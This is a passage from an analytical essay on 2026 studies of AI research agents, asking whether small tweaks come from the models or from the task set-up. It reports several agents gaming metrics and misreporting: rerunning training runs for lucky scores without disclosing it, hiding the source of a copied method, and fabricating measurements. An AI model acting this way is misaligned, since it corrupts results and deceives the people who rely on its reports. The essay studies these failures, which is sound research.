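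Almost every submission (96%) changed how long the model trains or how often it saves, but the experimenters more or less asked for this. The instructions for one task require a recipe that makes good use of the 12-hour final run, while the starter code finishes training in 46 minutes. Chi and colleagues reuse about 70% of the wording in all ten tasks, so the others probably contain the same requirement. These changes are therefore evidence that agents follow instructions rather than that they prefer small changes.

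### Did the algorithmic changes cause the higher scores?

Submissions that changed the learning method averaged 0.226, while the others averaged 0.126. The gap of 0.100 is large compared with its standard error of 0.022, but stronger systems change the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the change itself.

Suppose a strong agent always scores 0.20 and a weak one always scores 0.10, whatever they change. Each makes 100 submissions. The strong agent changes the learning method in 70 of them, and the weak agent in 20. The 90 submissions that change the learning method then average 0.178, and the other 110 average 0.127. The averages differ by 0.05 even though the kind of change had no effect on the scores.

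Differences between models can't explain the whole gap, because algorithmic submissions also scored higher within four of the five models. One unusually successful task can't explain it either, since without that task algorithmic submissions still average 0.182, compared with 0.128 for the others. But effort settings could contribute to the gap, because the same model may make more algorithmic changes, and do better work generally, when it runs at higher effort.

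The comparison also leaves out ideas that agents tried and undid. The 0.226 is therefore the average for algorithmic changes that looked good enough to submit. The average for all the algorithmic changes agents tried was probably lower.

The scale also favors risk, because a submission can lose at most 0.1 but gain up to 0.9. In the task of training a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, the shipped algorithm scored 74.9 on the original metric. One agent raised this to 77.1 and gained 0.079 on the common scale. Another lowered it to 64.4 and lost only 0.042. The second agent's drop on the original metric was almost five times the first agent's gain, but it counted about half as much. If the scale treated gains and losses equally, bold submissions might look less attractive.

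Even with these problems, the results count against the strong form of the environment explanation, in which small changes were the only rational choice. If that were true, the algorithmic submissions should not have done so well. On at least one task, an algorithmic change did much better than any of the tweaks.

### Copying a solver instead of learning by trial and error

That task was to train a small language model to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Before training, the model solves 60 of the 512 final boards. The shipped code trains it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model play many games and makes the moves from its better games more likely. After this training, the model solves 87.

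The agents that got perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation learning. They generated many boards, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. Imitation learning gives the model a correct move for each position, whereas reinforcement learning gives it little feedback when it rarely wins.

One agent went further and used a known method called DAgger. In simple imitation, a model sees only perfect games, so it doesn't learn what to do after a mistake. DAgger has the model play for itself, then adds the correct move for every position it reached, including the bad ones, to the training data.

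Five attempts solved all 512 boards and a sixth solved 511. These attempts changed the algorithm, because the model learned from a different signal, but the method was not new. It also required a program that can solve the puzzle, and most research problems have no equivalent.

In the simple model, imitation learning has a very large gain *G* and a small number of runs *k*. Four hours was enough because the agents only had to notice that a standard method suited the task better than the supplied one, rather than develop an unfamiliar idea over 40 runs.

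Not every agent noticed, and even the same model was inconsistent. Opus 5 solved every board at its three lowest effort levels but fewer than a quarter at its two highest. There was only one attempt at each level, so the difference may just be luck.

Another agent made its experiments much faster but still ended up with a standard technique. In the weight-averaging task, testing one combination of the 72 models took about 190 seconds, which allows about 75 tests in four hours. The agent kept all the weights and test images in GPU memory, which cut the time to 0.38 seconds, enough for nearly 38,000 tests. It then compared several ways of choosing the weights. Greedy selection, an established method that adds models one at a time, did best, and a method that learned the weights directly did almost as well.

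### What more reasoning effort changes

The share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% at the lowest effort level to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The table also gives average scores separately for the three GPT-5.6 models, the only ones with all six levels.

| Reasoning effort | Submissions that changed the learning method | Average score, GPT-5.6 models |
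|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.094 |
| Low | 39% | 0.129 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.134 |
| High | 49% | 0.161 |
| Extra high | 65% | 0.162 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.204 |

The rise from 8% to 64% somewhat overstates the effect, because the 8% covers only GPT-5.6, while the 64% also includes the two Claude models. From low effort upwards, where all five models are included, the share rises from 39% to 64%.

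More effort helped the GPT-5.6 models but not Opus 5, which averaged 0.272 at low effort and 0.225 at maximum effort. The Sokoban task caused that fall. On the other nine tasks, Opus 5's average stayed between 0.19 and 0.23. Sokoban also accounts for slightly more than half of the GPT-5.6 models' improvement. Without it, their average rose from 0.097 to 0.153.

Chi and colleagues argue that effort works by making agents attempt algorithmic changes, not by making the attempts better. Their own averages suggest that this explains only about half of the improvement. If effort changed only the mix of submissions, the expected averages would be

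lowest effort: 0.08 × 0.226 + 0.92 × 0.126 = 0.134

highest effort: 0.64 × 0.226 + 0.36 × 0.126 = 0.190

That is a rise of 0.056, compared with an actual rise of 0.102. The calculation also assumes that the whole gap between the two kinds of submission is causal, which probably overstates the effect. The rest of the improvement must come from better work or fewer failures. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 were at the two lowest effort levels.

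### Is effort part of the agent or part of the budget?

Reasoning effort can be seen as a property of the agent. Low-effort and high-effort agents get the same code, metric, GPU and four hours, and a better loss function would improve their scores equally. Yet in Codex, the median agent ran four evaluations and edited 18 lines at the lowest effort level, compared with 16 evaluations and 246 lines at the highest. The low-effort agent had time for more experiments but didn't run them. On this reading, small changes come from how the agent works, which supports the model explanation.

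But the experimenter also sets the effort level, and a low level limits how much the agent can think, much as a five-minute limit restricts how long a model can train. In Codex, the median agent wrote about 11,000 tokens per task at the lowest level and 109,000 at the highest, and the median cost rose from $1.69 to $34.60. If effort counts as a budget, the same model becomes bolder when the experimenter relaxes a limit, as the weak form of the environment explanation predicts.

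Both readings can be true under the simple model. An agent that thinks for longer can catch mistakes before it starts a run, so a bold idea is more likely to succeed and needs fewer runs. Tweaks may therefore be the better choice at low effort.

The result counts mainly against the extreme versions of both explanations. Agents at higher effort settings made larger changes with the same code, metric and working time, so those conditions did not force agents to make small ones. The same models made algorithmic changes at higher settings, so they were capable of them. It remains unclear whether low-effort agents don't think of such changes, or think of them and decide against them.

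Researchers could help separate these possibilities by instructing low-effort agents to change the loss or the update rule. If these agents do as well as high-effort agents, they could already make such changes but weren't inclined to. If most of them fail, they were sensible to avoid algorithmic changes.

### Same harness, different working habits

Agents also differ in how they search, even when they end up with similar kinds of solution. In Li and colleagues' AutoLab runs, GLM-5.2 produced an average of 16 versions of its code for evaluation per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 2.5. Gemini's first version already reached 84% of its best score, while GPT-5.5's first version reached only 45%, so GPT-5.5 made much more of its progress later.

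Gemini and GPT-5.5 also used little of the available time. They spent 66 and 70 minutes per task on average, although the budgets ranged from 2 to 12 hours and their instructions were to use all of the time.

But every model stacked known techniques more often than anything else, so the models varied much more in persistence than in the kind of solution they produced. Stacking may work so well on AutoLab's weak starter code that every sensible agent does it, or current models may have learned similar habits. Comparing models in one set-up can't show which explanation is right.

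### A reminder after every five commits

Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed is a more controlled test of habits. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness around another model, LongCat 2.0. Opus watched LongCat work on three software-optimization tasks and revised the harness over four rounds. Opus could change only the opening instructions, a few standing rules and some *hooks*, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points.

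The final version added instructions for the agent to identify what the test actually rewards, save its best verified result before risky edits, and try a larger structural change when progress stalls. After every five commits, a hook repeated the last instruction with a question about whether the agent's score had plateaued.

On the `agent_tool_routing` task, the agent had been refining a Python program. After the reminder, it rewrote the program in C, which usually runs much faster, and the score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The model evidently could write the C version but hadn't done so while it was making small improvements to the Python one.

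This is only one example, and the agent might have switched to C anyway. The rewrite was also a large change to the software rather than a new way for a model to learn. The table shows how the average score changed when the researchers used the finished harness on other tasks and with another model.

| Where the researchers used the new harness | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used to develop it, LongCat 2.0 | +0.12 |
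| Other software-optimization tasks, LongCat 2.0 | +0.06 |
| Software-optimization tasks, GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated kinds of task | No clear gain |

The gain on the three original tasks probably includes some overfitting, because Opus designed the harness around them. The smaller gains on other tasks are more informative, but they come from all three additions together, and Li and colleagues did not test the reminder alone. Opus also did not design the harness for the kind of model-training tasks in AutoLab, so there is no good evidence that the reminder would help an agent in autoresearch.

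Differences between general-purpose harnesses mattered less. When Li and colleagues switched the harness for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, no model's average best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. The averages over all attempts changed by up to 0.055, mainly because some harnesses made the models more consistent.

More specialized harnesses can change an agent's behavior more. The six agents that Zou and colleagues ran on the same model differed more than threefold in how far they moved from the starter code. *AutoRL* (November 2026) compared a team of specialized agents with an ordinary Codex agent, both running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each had to improve a small model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, with the same data and 273 training steps. The team applied 20 changes and withdrew four, while the ordinary agent applied six and withdrew three. The small model's accuracy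 reached 41.6% with the team and 32.1% with the ordinary agent.

These counts measure how many changes the agents made, not how large the changes were. The team also had tools for changing the training method during a run and undoing a bad change without going back to an earlier copy of the model. Each experiment therefore took fewer resources, so the difference in behavior may come from these tools as well as from the way the team was organized.

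### Specialists that look in different places

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) made each copy of Claude Opus 4.7 responsible for a different part of training, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the data. The agents could read a shared record of earlier proposals, scores and failures. Once started, the system ran 1,197 experiments on three tasks without human intervention.

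To test the design, Ning and colleagues ran four versions of the system on Parameter Golf, a public contest that allows at most ten minutes on eight GPUs to train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes. All four versions started from the same code, which scored 1.0810 bits per byte, and each submitted 200 experiments.

| Agents | Best score (lower is better) | Number of improvements | Effective number of ideas |
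|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 |
| Ten identical agents | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 |
| One generalist | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 |
| Ten specialists without the shared record | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 |

To calculate the effective number of ideas, the researchers grouped proposals with similar wording and computed

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is the share of proposals in group *i*. If 200 proposals fall evenly into 40 groups, the result is 40. If most of them fall into one group, it is much lower. The generalist made 35 of its 200 proposals in a single group, and 32 of those crashed before training began.

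The same model proposed about three times as many distinct ideas when its copies had different roles. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, since an agent that may discuss only optimizers will use different words from one that may discuss only architecture. But variety alone did not produce good results. Specialists without the shared record proposed nearly as many distinct ideas but found only three improvements.

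The record was useful partly because it kept failed but promising experiments available for later use. One agent added a loss term that improved the score but put the submission 2,056 bytes over the size limit. Nine experiments later, another submission included the same loss term and met the limit by saving space elsewhere.

Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences in score may be due to luck. The specialists also got instructions beyond their topics. The architecture specialist was told that if its idea was to "change one number", it was probably working in the wrong area. Some of the variety therefore came from instructions that discouraged small changes.

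### Were the recipes really non-trivial?

The three final recipes differ a lot in how much they changed.

| Task | Result before and after | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 1.0810 to 1.0722 bits per byte (lower is better) | New loss term during evaluation, small changes to attention, better compression |
| NanoChat-D12 | 0.1618 to 0.2244 on a set of language tests (higher is better) | Different attention pattern, much longer training |
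| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 26.36 to 25.15 seconds to train an image classifier (lower is better) | Fewer progress checks, shorter run, higher learning rate, shorter warmup |

Parameter Golf best supports the word "non-trivial". The contest lets a model learn from each piece of test text after it has been scored on that piece. The agents added a loss term to these updates to keep the model's raw output scores from growing too large. This is an algorithmic change that a search over the existing settings could not have made. The total improvement was only 0.81%, but the starting code was the best public entry at the time, so there was little room to improve.

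On NanoChat-D12, the score rose by 38.7%, mostly because the agents trained the model for longer. They first changed the attention pattern, which raised the score from 0.1618 to 0.1695 (12% of the gain). They then used the remaining time to train on more text, which raised it to 0.2241 (87%). A small addition to the model's output layer brought it to 0.2244 (less than 1%).

Ning and colleagues describe the attention change as a rewrite, but nanochat's documentation on Mintlify lists the attention pattern as a setting that can be changed from "SSSL" to "L". The edit was a tweak, and the difficult part for the agent was working out that the old pattern used a slow calculation on this hardware.

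The agents also raised the target ratio of training data to model size from 12 to about 130. A faster attention calculation is unlikely to have freed enough time for ten times as much training, so the original recipe probably left much of its 90-minute limit unused.

The image-classification recipe contains only tweaks. The agents skipped most of the progress checks during training, cut the number of passes through the data from 45 to 42, raised the learning rate and made it reach its peak sooner. An earlier version was nearly as fast but reached only 95.956% accuracy, short of the required 96%. The final version passed with 96.008%, a margin of less than one of the 10,000 test images, so it might not pass again with different random seeds.

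Ning and colleagues also report that 157 of the 1,197 experiments (13%) concerned architecture, which they consider a lower limit on the share of proposals that went beyond tuning. However, architecture specialist was one of the ten roles in Parameter Golf and one of the five in each of the other tasks. If every role had submitted the same number of experiments, architecture specialists would have submitted about 149. The 13% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers divided the work, and it would have been higher if they had assigned more agents to architecture.

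"Non-trivial" therefore fairly describes the Parameter Golf recipe and the diagnosis behind the NanoChat recipe, but not the image-classification recipe. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined and transferred known techniques and did not invent a new type of architecture. They also didn't compare the agents with a conventional tuning program, which might have found most of the improvements on the second and third tasks.

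## What do agents do when the conditions are loosened?

If the set-up alone kept agents' changes small, loosening it should lead agents to produce larger ideas, some of which should work. Four studies from 2026 loosen at least one condition. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which gives an agent a large amount of compute to invent a training method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports six-day projects called *shadow evaluations*, in which the agent works on the same question as a human paper it never sees. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ResearchArena, a test that gives agents only a field of computer science to work in. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) ask agents for research ideas but run no experiments.

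| Study | Code | Metric | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval (Owen and Bye) | Kept: a starting codebase | Kept: a baseline score to beat | Loosened: 3,000 GPU-hours per agent |
| Shadow evaluations (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | Loosened: no program to improve | Loosened: an open question, with human experts as graders | Loosened: six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs |
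| ResearchArena (Zhang and colleagues) | Loosened: the agent writes its own | Loosened: AI reviewers grade a finished paper | Mostly kept: modest hardware and a time limit |
| Idea generation (Tang and Yang) | Removed, but the agent starts from five papers | Removed: the prompts ask for novelty | Removed: nothing to run |

None of these studies ran the same agent on both tight and loose versions of a task, so they can show whether larger ideas appear, but not which condition had been limiting them.

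### 3,000 GPU-hours and a score to beat

InnovationEval loosens only the budget. The agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to develop a new post-training technique (a way to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text) that beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 36,000 autoresearch runs and 750 times the four hours that agents get in AI4AI-Bench.

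Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper in training, and neither had internet access. The measure is the share of the human method's gain that the agent achieves:

share = (agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, an agent with 51.5 would get 15%.

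Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so it allowed fewer updates in the same training time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

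Both agents also used some of their compute to repeat nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky result. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

If the metric is noisy, a larger compute budget also lets an agent raise its score without a new idea, by rerunning the same code and keeping the best result.

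SDPO is a demanding comparison because it worked well enough to publish, and we don't know how many human attempts at the same problem failed. No human team was given the same codebase and 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. InnovationEval also covers only one method so far. Still, the lack of anything original that worked, rather than the failure to match SDPO, counts against the idea that a short budget was the main obstacle.

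### Knowing the answer was not enough

While Owen and Bye were finishing the study, new models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. That made them a good test of whether an agent can get a successful method to work when it already knows the method, though not of whether it can invent one.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting codebase for "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, dropped it after several negative experiments, and submitted a different method. What it claimed as that method's main novelty contributed little to the score. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these models matched the original result.

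To separate ideas from execution, we can split *q*, the simple model's probability that a bold idea succeeds, into two parts:

q = a × b

where *a* is the chance that the agent thinks of a good method and *b* is the chance that it gets a good method to work. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, which gives the *q* of 0.1 used earlier, and a bold idea has to gain 12 times as much as a tweak. Telling the agent the method raises *a* to 1 and *q* to 0.5, and the required ratio falls to 2.4. But if *b* is only 0.1, then *q* can't rise above 0.1 however good the agent's ideas are, and the ratio can't fall below 12.

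The tests with SDPO suggest that *b* is well below 1, even with plenty of compute. *ResearchGym* found the same with GPT-5, which mostly failed to beat the baselines after being told the main idea. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of four attempts at autonomous research with older models failed during implementation or evaluation.

Astra's partial copy beat everything the agents had invented, so knowing the idea did help. Matching a paper's best score is also harder than getting its method to work, because published results often depend on settings that took the researchers months to find.

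Fable 5.1's attempt is the most informative of the three because the agent dropped a method that works, although InnovationEval let it decide when to give up. An agent can evidently search greedily without a rule that makes it do so.

### Two open questions

The shadow evaluations loosened all three conditions, although the agents still had a deadline. The first research question was whether a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behavior, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes TabPFN less accurate. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data.

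The people who had written papers on these questions graded the agents' papers as they would grade a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

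Originality was the personas paper's highest score and tied for the other paper's highest. Both reviewers noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents therefore didn't start with small ideas, but their ideas shrank as the projects went on. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

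*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* identifies five recurring failures:

- Poor judgment about what counts as publishable research. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. When an experiment was too weak, they narrowed the claim instead of designing a stronger experiment.
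- Failure to back out of dead ends. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such alarm could work.
- Poor awareness of time and money. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after five.
- Drifting away from instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, for example, which would have disqualified them at the conference.

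The first three failures probably reinforced each other. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis and gave it a quick, weak test. A test that detects a real effect only 30% of the time rejects seven good ideas out of ten. An agent that works down its list this way ends up with its least ambitious idea, even if its best one was right. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none exist.

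These agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs and compiled complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question on this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. So when we say that agents struggle with execution, we mainly mean that they have trouble choosing an experiment that would settle the question and continuing with a good method when the first results are poor.

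The agents could also have restarted the project by creating helper agents with empty conversations, which is roughly the kind of fresh start that helped in *Fork-and-Flush*. They rarely did this, although they routinely used helpers for other jobs.

### Would more time have helped?

The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations doubt that limited resources held the agents back. Neither agent used all of its resources, and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than to their number. The original papers took months of work and far more GPU time, but their authors helped set the agents' compute budget, which had to cover only one question from each paper. The deadline is hardly limiting an agent that settles on a method after five hours with more than four days left.

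The agents may have settled for negative results partly because they had to hand in a paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Once a promising idea has failed, a thorough negative result is a fairly safe way to complete a nine-page paper. This can explain why the final papers were negative, but not why the agents rejected their hypotheses so early.

More reasoning helped somewhat. In pilot runs on the same questions, Claude Opus 4.8 worked without reasoning, skimmed the literature and finished within a few days. The later runs, at a high reasoning setting, produced better papers with the same basic failures. This agrees with AI4AI-Bench, where agents made more algorithmic changes at higher reasoning effort, but here the agents still didn't produce a result that the reviewers would accept.

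The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on the TabPFN question shows that agents can misjudge a budget in either direction. Opus underspent, while Sol spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Sol spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began to scale up a solution, so its experiments were still weak even though it explored for longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in InnovationEval, where it behaved differently. When it had a baseline to beat, it reran experiments for lucky scores without disclosing this, but when it had an open question and no score, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The comparison is only suggestive, because there was just one open-ended run and the harness, task and reasoning setting also differed. Still, it fits the view that a metric changes how agents behave, even if removing the metric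 doesn't make their ideas work.

### Agents that choose their own topic

Unlike agents given an open question, the agents in ResearchArena chose what to study. Zhang and colleagues gave three agents only a field, such as computer vision or compiler optimization, and left the rest to them. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total. Each paper cost about $9, a much tighter budget than in the shadow evaluations.

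The instructions ruled out the smallest tweaks by giving "change hyperparameter X from 0.1 to 0.01" as an example of a bad idea, but they also required agents to reject any idea that needed more hardware or time than was available.

An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to the ICLR conference (5.42). Three other AI reviewers then read the papers together with the code and logs. Claude Code's average fell to 4.60, and the best of the 117 papers got 6.0, below the 8 required for acceptance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none reached the level of a top venue.

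That conclusion is probably right, but the threshold of 8 is less reliable than it looks. No human papers went through the stricter review, so we don't know how many accepted human papers would pass. The three reviewers also disagreed widely, giving the same papers average scores of 2.9, 4.0 and 5.7. The experiment files are stronger evidence, because Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether the numbers in each paper matched them.

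| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers proposing a method | 46% | 13% | 79% |
| Empirical studies | 46% | 87% | 10% |
| Experiments too limited for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Average time per paper | 13.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |

All three agents had the same instructions and hardware, yet they chose very different kinds of research. Codex mostly ran small controlled studies and labeled many of them pilots. Kimi Code mostly announced new methods with names and acronyms. The differences must come from the models and their harnesses, since everything else was the same.

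The table also shows why counting proposed methods can mislead. Kimi Code was by far the boldest agent by that count, but in one of its papers the "measurements" were random numbers generated around hard-coded values. It planned the most experiments per paper (13.2, compared with 5.7 for Codex) and spent the least time on them. In the simple model's terms, Kimi Code tried many bold ideas with a low *q* and covered up the failures. Codex's small studies were more sensible for an agent with a few hours and one GPU.

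### Faster GPUs, the same budget

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hardware was the limit. They had Codex repeat its work in the eight fields that need a GPU, using H100s instead of the slower A6000. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, rising in three fields, falling in four and staying the same in one. They conclude that compute is not the bottleneck.

The test gave Codex faster hardware but not a longer project, because the budget stayed the same. The paper lists one H100 in its description of the set-up and eight in the results, so it is also unclear how much faster the hardware was. The experiment suggests that Codex can't turn extra computing power into better papers when everything else stays the same, but it doesn't show what Codex would do with a month.

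Even in an open set-up, the wording of the task can influence what the agent does. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) formed its own questions and carried them through to finished papers without research input from people. In development runs, the kind of research it did changed with the one or two sentences that defined the area. That so little text made a visible difference supports the weak form of the environment explanation, but it isn't clear that the wording also changed how ambitious the research was. AI reviewers considered the five final papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low.

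### Ideas that no one has to test

Tang and Yang's agents wrote research proposals but never had to carry them out, so a bold idea could not break code, lower a score or use up a compute budget. Five agent frameworks, each paired with five language models, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five related papers. In every framework the agents were told to produce novel ideas, and in all but the simplest they could search for more literature.

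To compare ideas, the researchers computed an embedding of each text and calculated

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two texts. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the texts become less similar. Breadth is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. Distance from the start is measured from an idea to the center of its five starting papers.

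| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within an area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were more similar to each other than human papers were, and stayed closer to the literature they started from. The agents had no metric or short budget, so neither can explain this. But the five starting papers may have anchored them much as starter code does.

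The comparison with humans is also somewhat unfair to the agents. For distance, the human papers were later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers, possibly in a single sentence about a side issue, while the agents had to build on all five. For breadth, the human papers were the starting papers. An AI idea typically combines several of these, and combinations tend to lie nearer the middle than the papers they combine. Human researchers given the same assignment would probably also have scored below 0.599 and 0.410.

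Differences between the frameworks are more informative because the agents all had the same assignment. The simplest framework, a single request with no literature search, produced ideas at an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. Agent Laboratory, where several agents discuss a proposal and the instructions call for ideas "unlike anything seen before", reached 0.382, which closes about four-fifths of the gap between the simplest framework and human papers. However, Agent Laboratory's ideas were more similar to one another than those of any other framework (0.541).

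GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, stayed closer to the starting papers (0.289) and had a narrower range of ideas (0.518) than the other four, which were small open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters.

Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4% had a method that wasn't. Most of these methods could still be old, since they were only checked against five papers. Even so, the agents readily suggested a different method when they didn't have to make it work. GPT-5 also proposed mostly algorithmic ideas in Si and colleagues' mathematics task. So a lack of alternative methods is unlikely to be why agents given a training script end up tuning it.

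### Did training teach agents to think small?

The environment explanation could still hold, because these studies loosened the conditions only after the models had been trained. Developers train models on many short tasks with automatic scores because these are easy to grade, and a model may keep the quick, safe habits that score well there even when it gets six days and an open question. Each study also kept some constraints. InnovationEval kept a baseline score, agents in the shadow evaluations were told that they would be graded by conference standards, and ResearchArena had agents review and revise their own work until it passed a threshold.

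The best evidence for this reply is the experiment by Si and colleagues in which Qwen3-30B, after training on average scores, proposed little besides two simple ideas. Training on scored tasks can therefore narrow a model's suggestions. But the researchers trained and tested Qwen on the same kind of task, so we don't know whether its suggestions would also have been narrower in open-ended research. Qwen3-30B is also a small model, and developers train frontier models on a much wider range of tasks.

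Other evidence fits the reply but doesn't show that training is the cause. *InnovatorBench*, which tested agents on 20 research tasks, reports that models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 were impatient, managed resources badly and relied too much on template-based reasoning. Impatience hurts performance on these tasks because agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the organizers of another benchmark had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

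The same tendency appears outside machine learning research. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had agents work out an AI judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. The agents improved when they could request more scores, but by default they didn't use all the scores they were allowed. Fable 5 beat every other model when scores were scarce, but it did no better with the largest budget and leveled off near the much older Opus 4.6. A model trained mainly to do well quickly might behave like this, but so might one that is bad at long projects.

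*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* offers a different explanation for the bad timing. Models learn from text by and about people, for whom a few hours is a short time. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in those hours but doesn't seem to realize it. If this is right, the bad timing comes from human writing rather than from short scored tasks, and longer training tasks would correct it only if they also taught the agent how fast it works.

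If the reply is correct, it changes what the environment explanation claims. A habit that an agent carries into every new set-up belongs to the model, whatever created it. Loosening the conditions of one experiment wouldn't remove the habit, so people using today's agents would see the same result as if the model explanation were true. The difference between the two explanations matters to developers, who could try to remove the habit through training.

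Training agents to do open-ended research would require a way to reward good work. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) may be a start, since they repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so it isn't known whether these reviewers would recognize a good one. Better instructions are an easier remedy, but so far a weak one. When the researchers asked Fable 5 to improve the harness after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how quickly targeted training and better harnesses could overcome the agents' limits, and plan to repeat the evaluations regularly to find out.

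OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project, plans tasks with budgets of up to 20,864 H100-hours per run, about seven times what each agent had in InnovationEval. Agents will still start from a human recipe and be scored by a fixed automatic test, so the project will loosen only the budget.

To test the reply directly, developers could train one copy of a model on tasks that last a few hours and have a visible score, and another copy on long projects graded only at the end. Both copies would then work on the same open question with the same budget. If the second copy made bolder choices and more of them worked, the first copy's caution would have come from its training.
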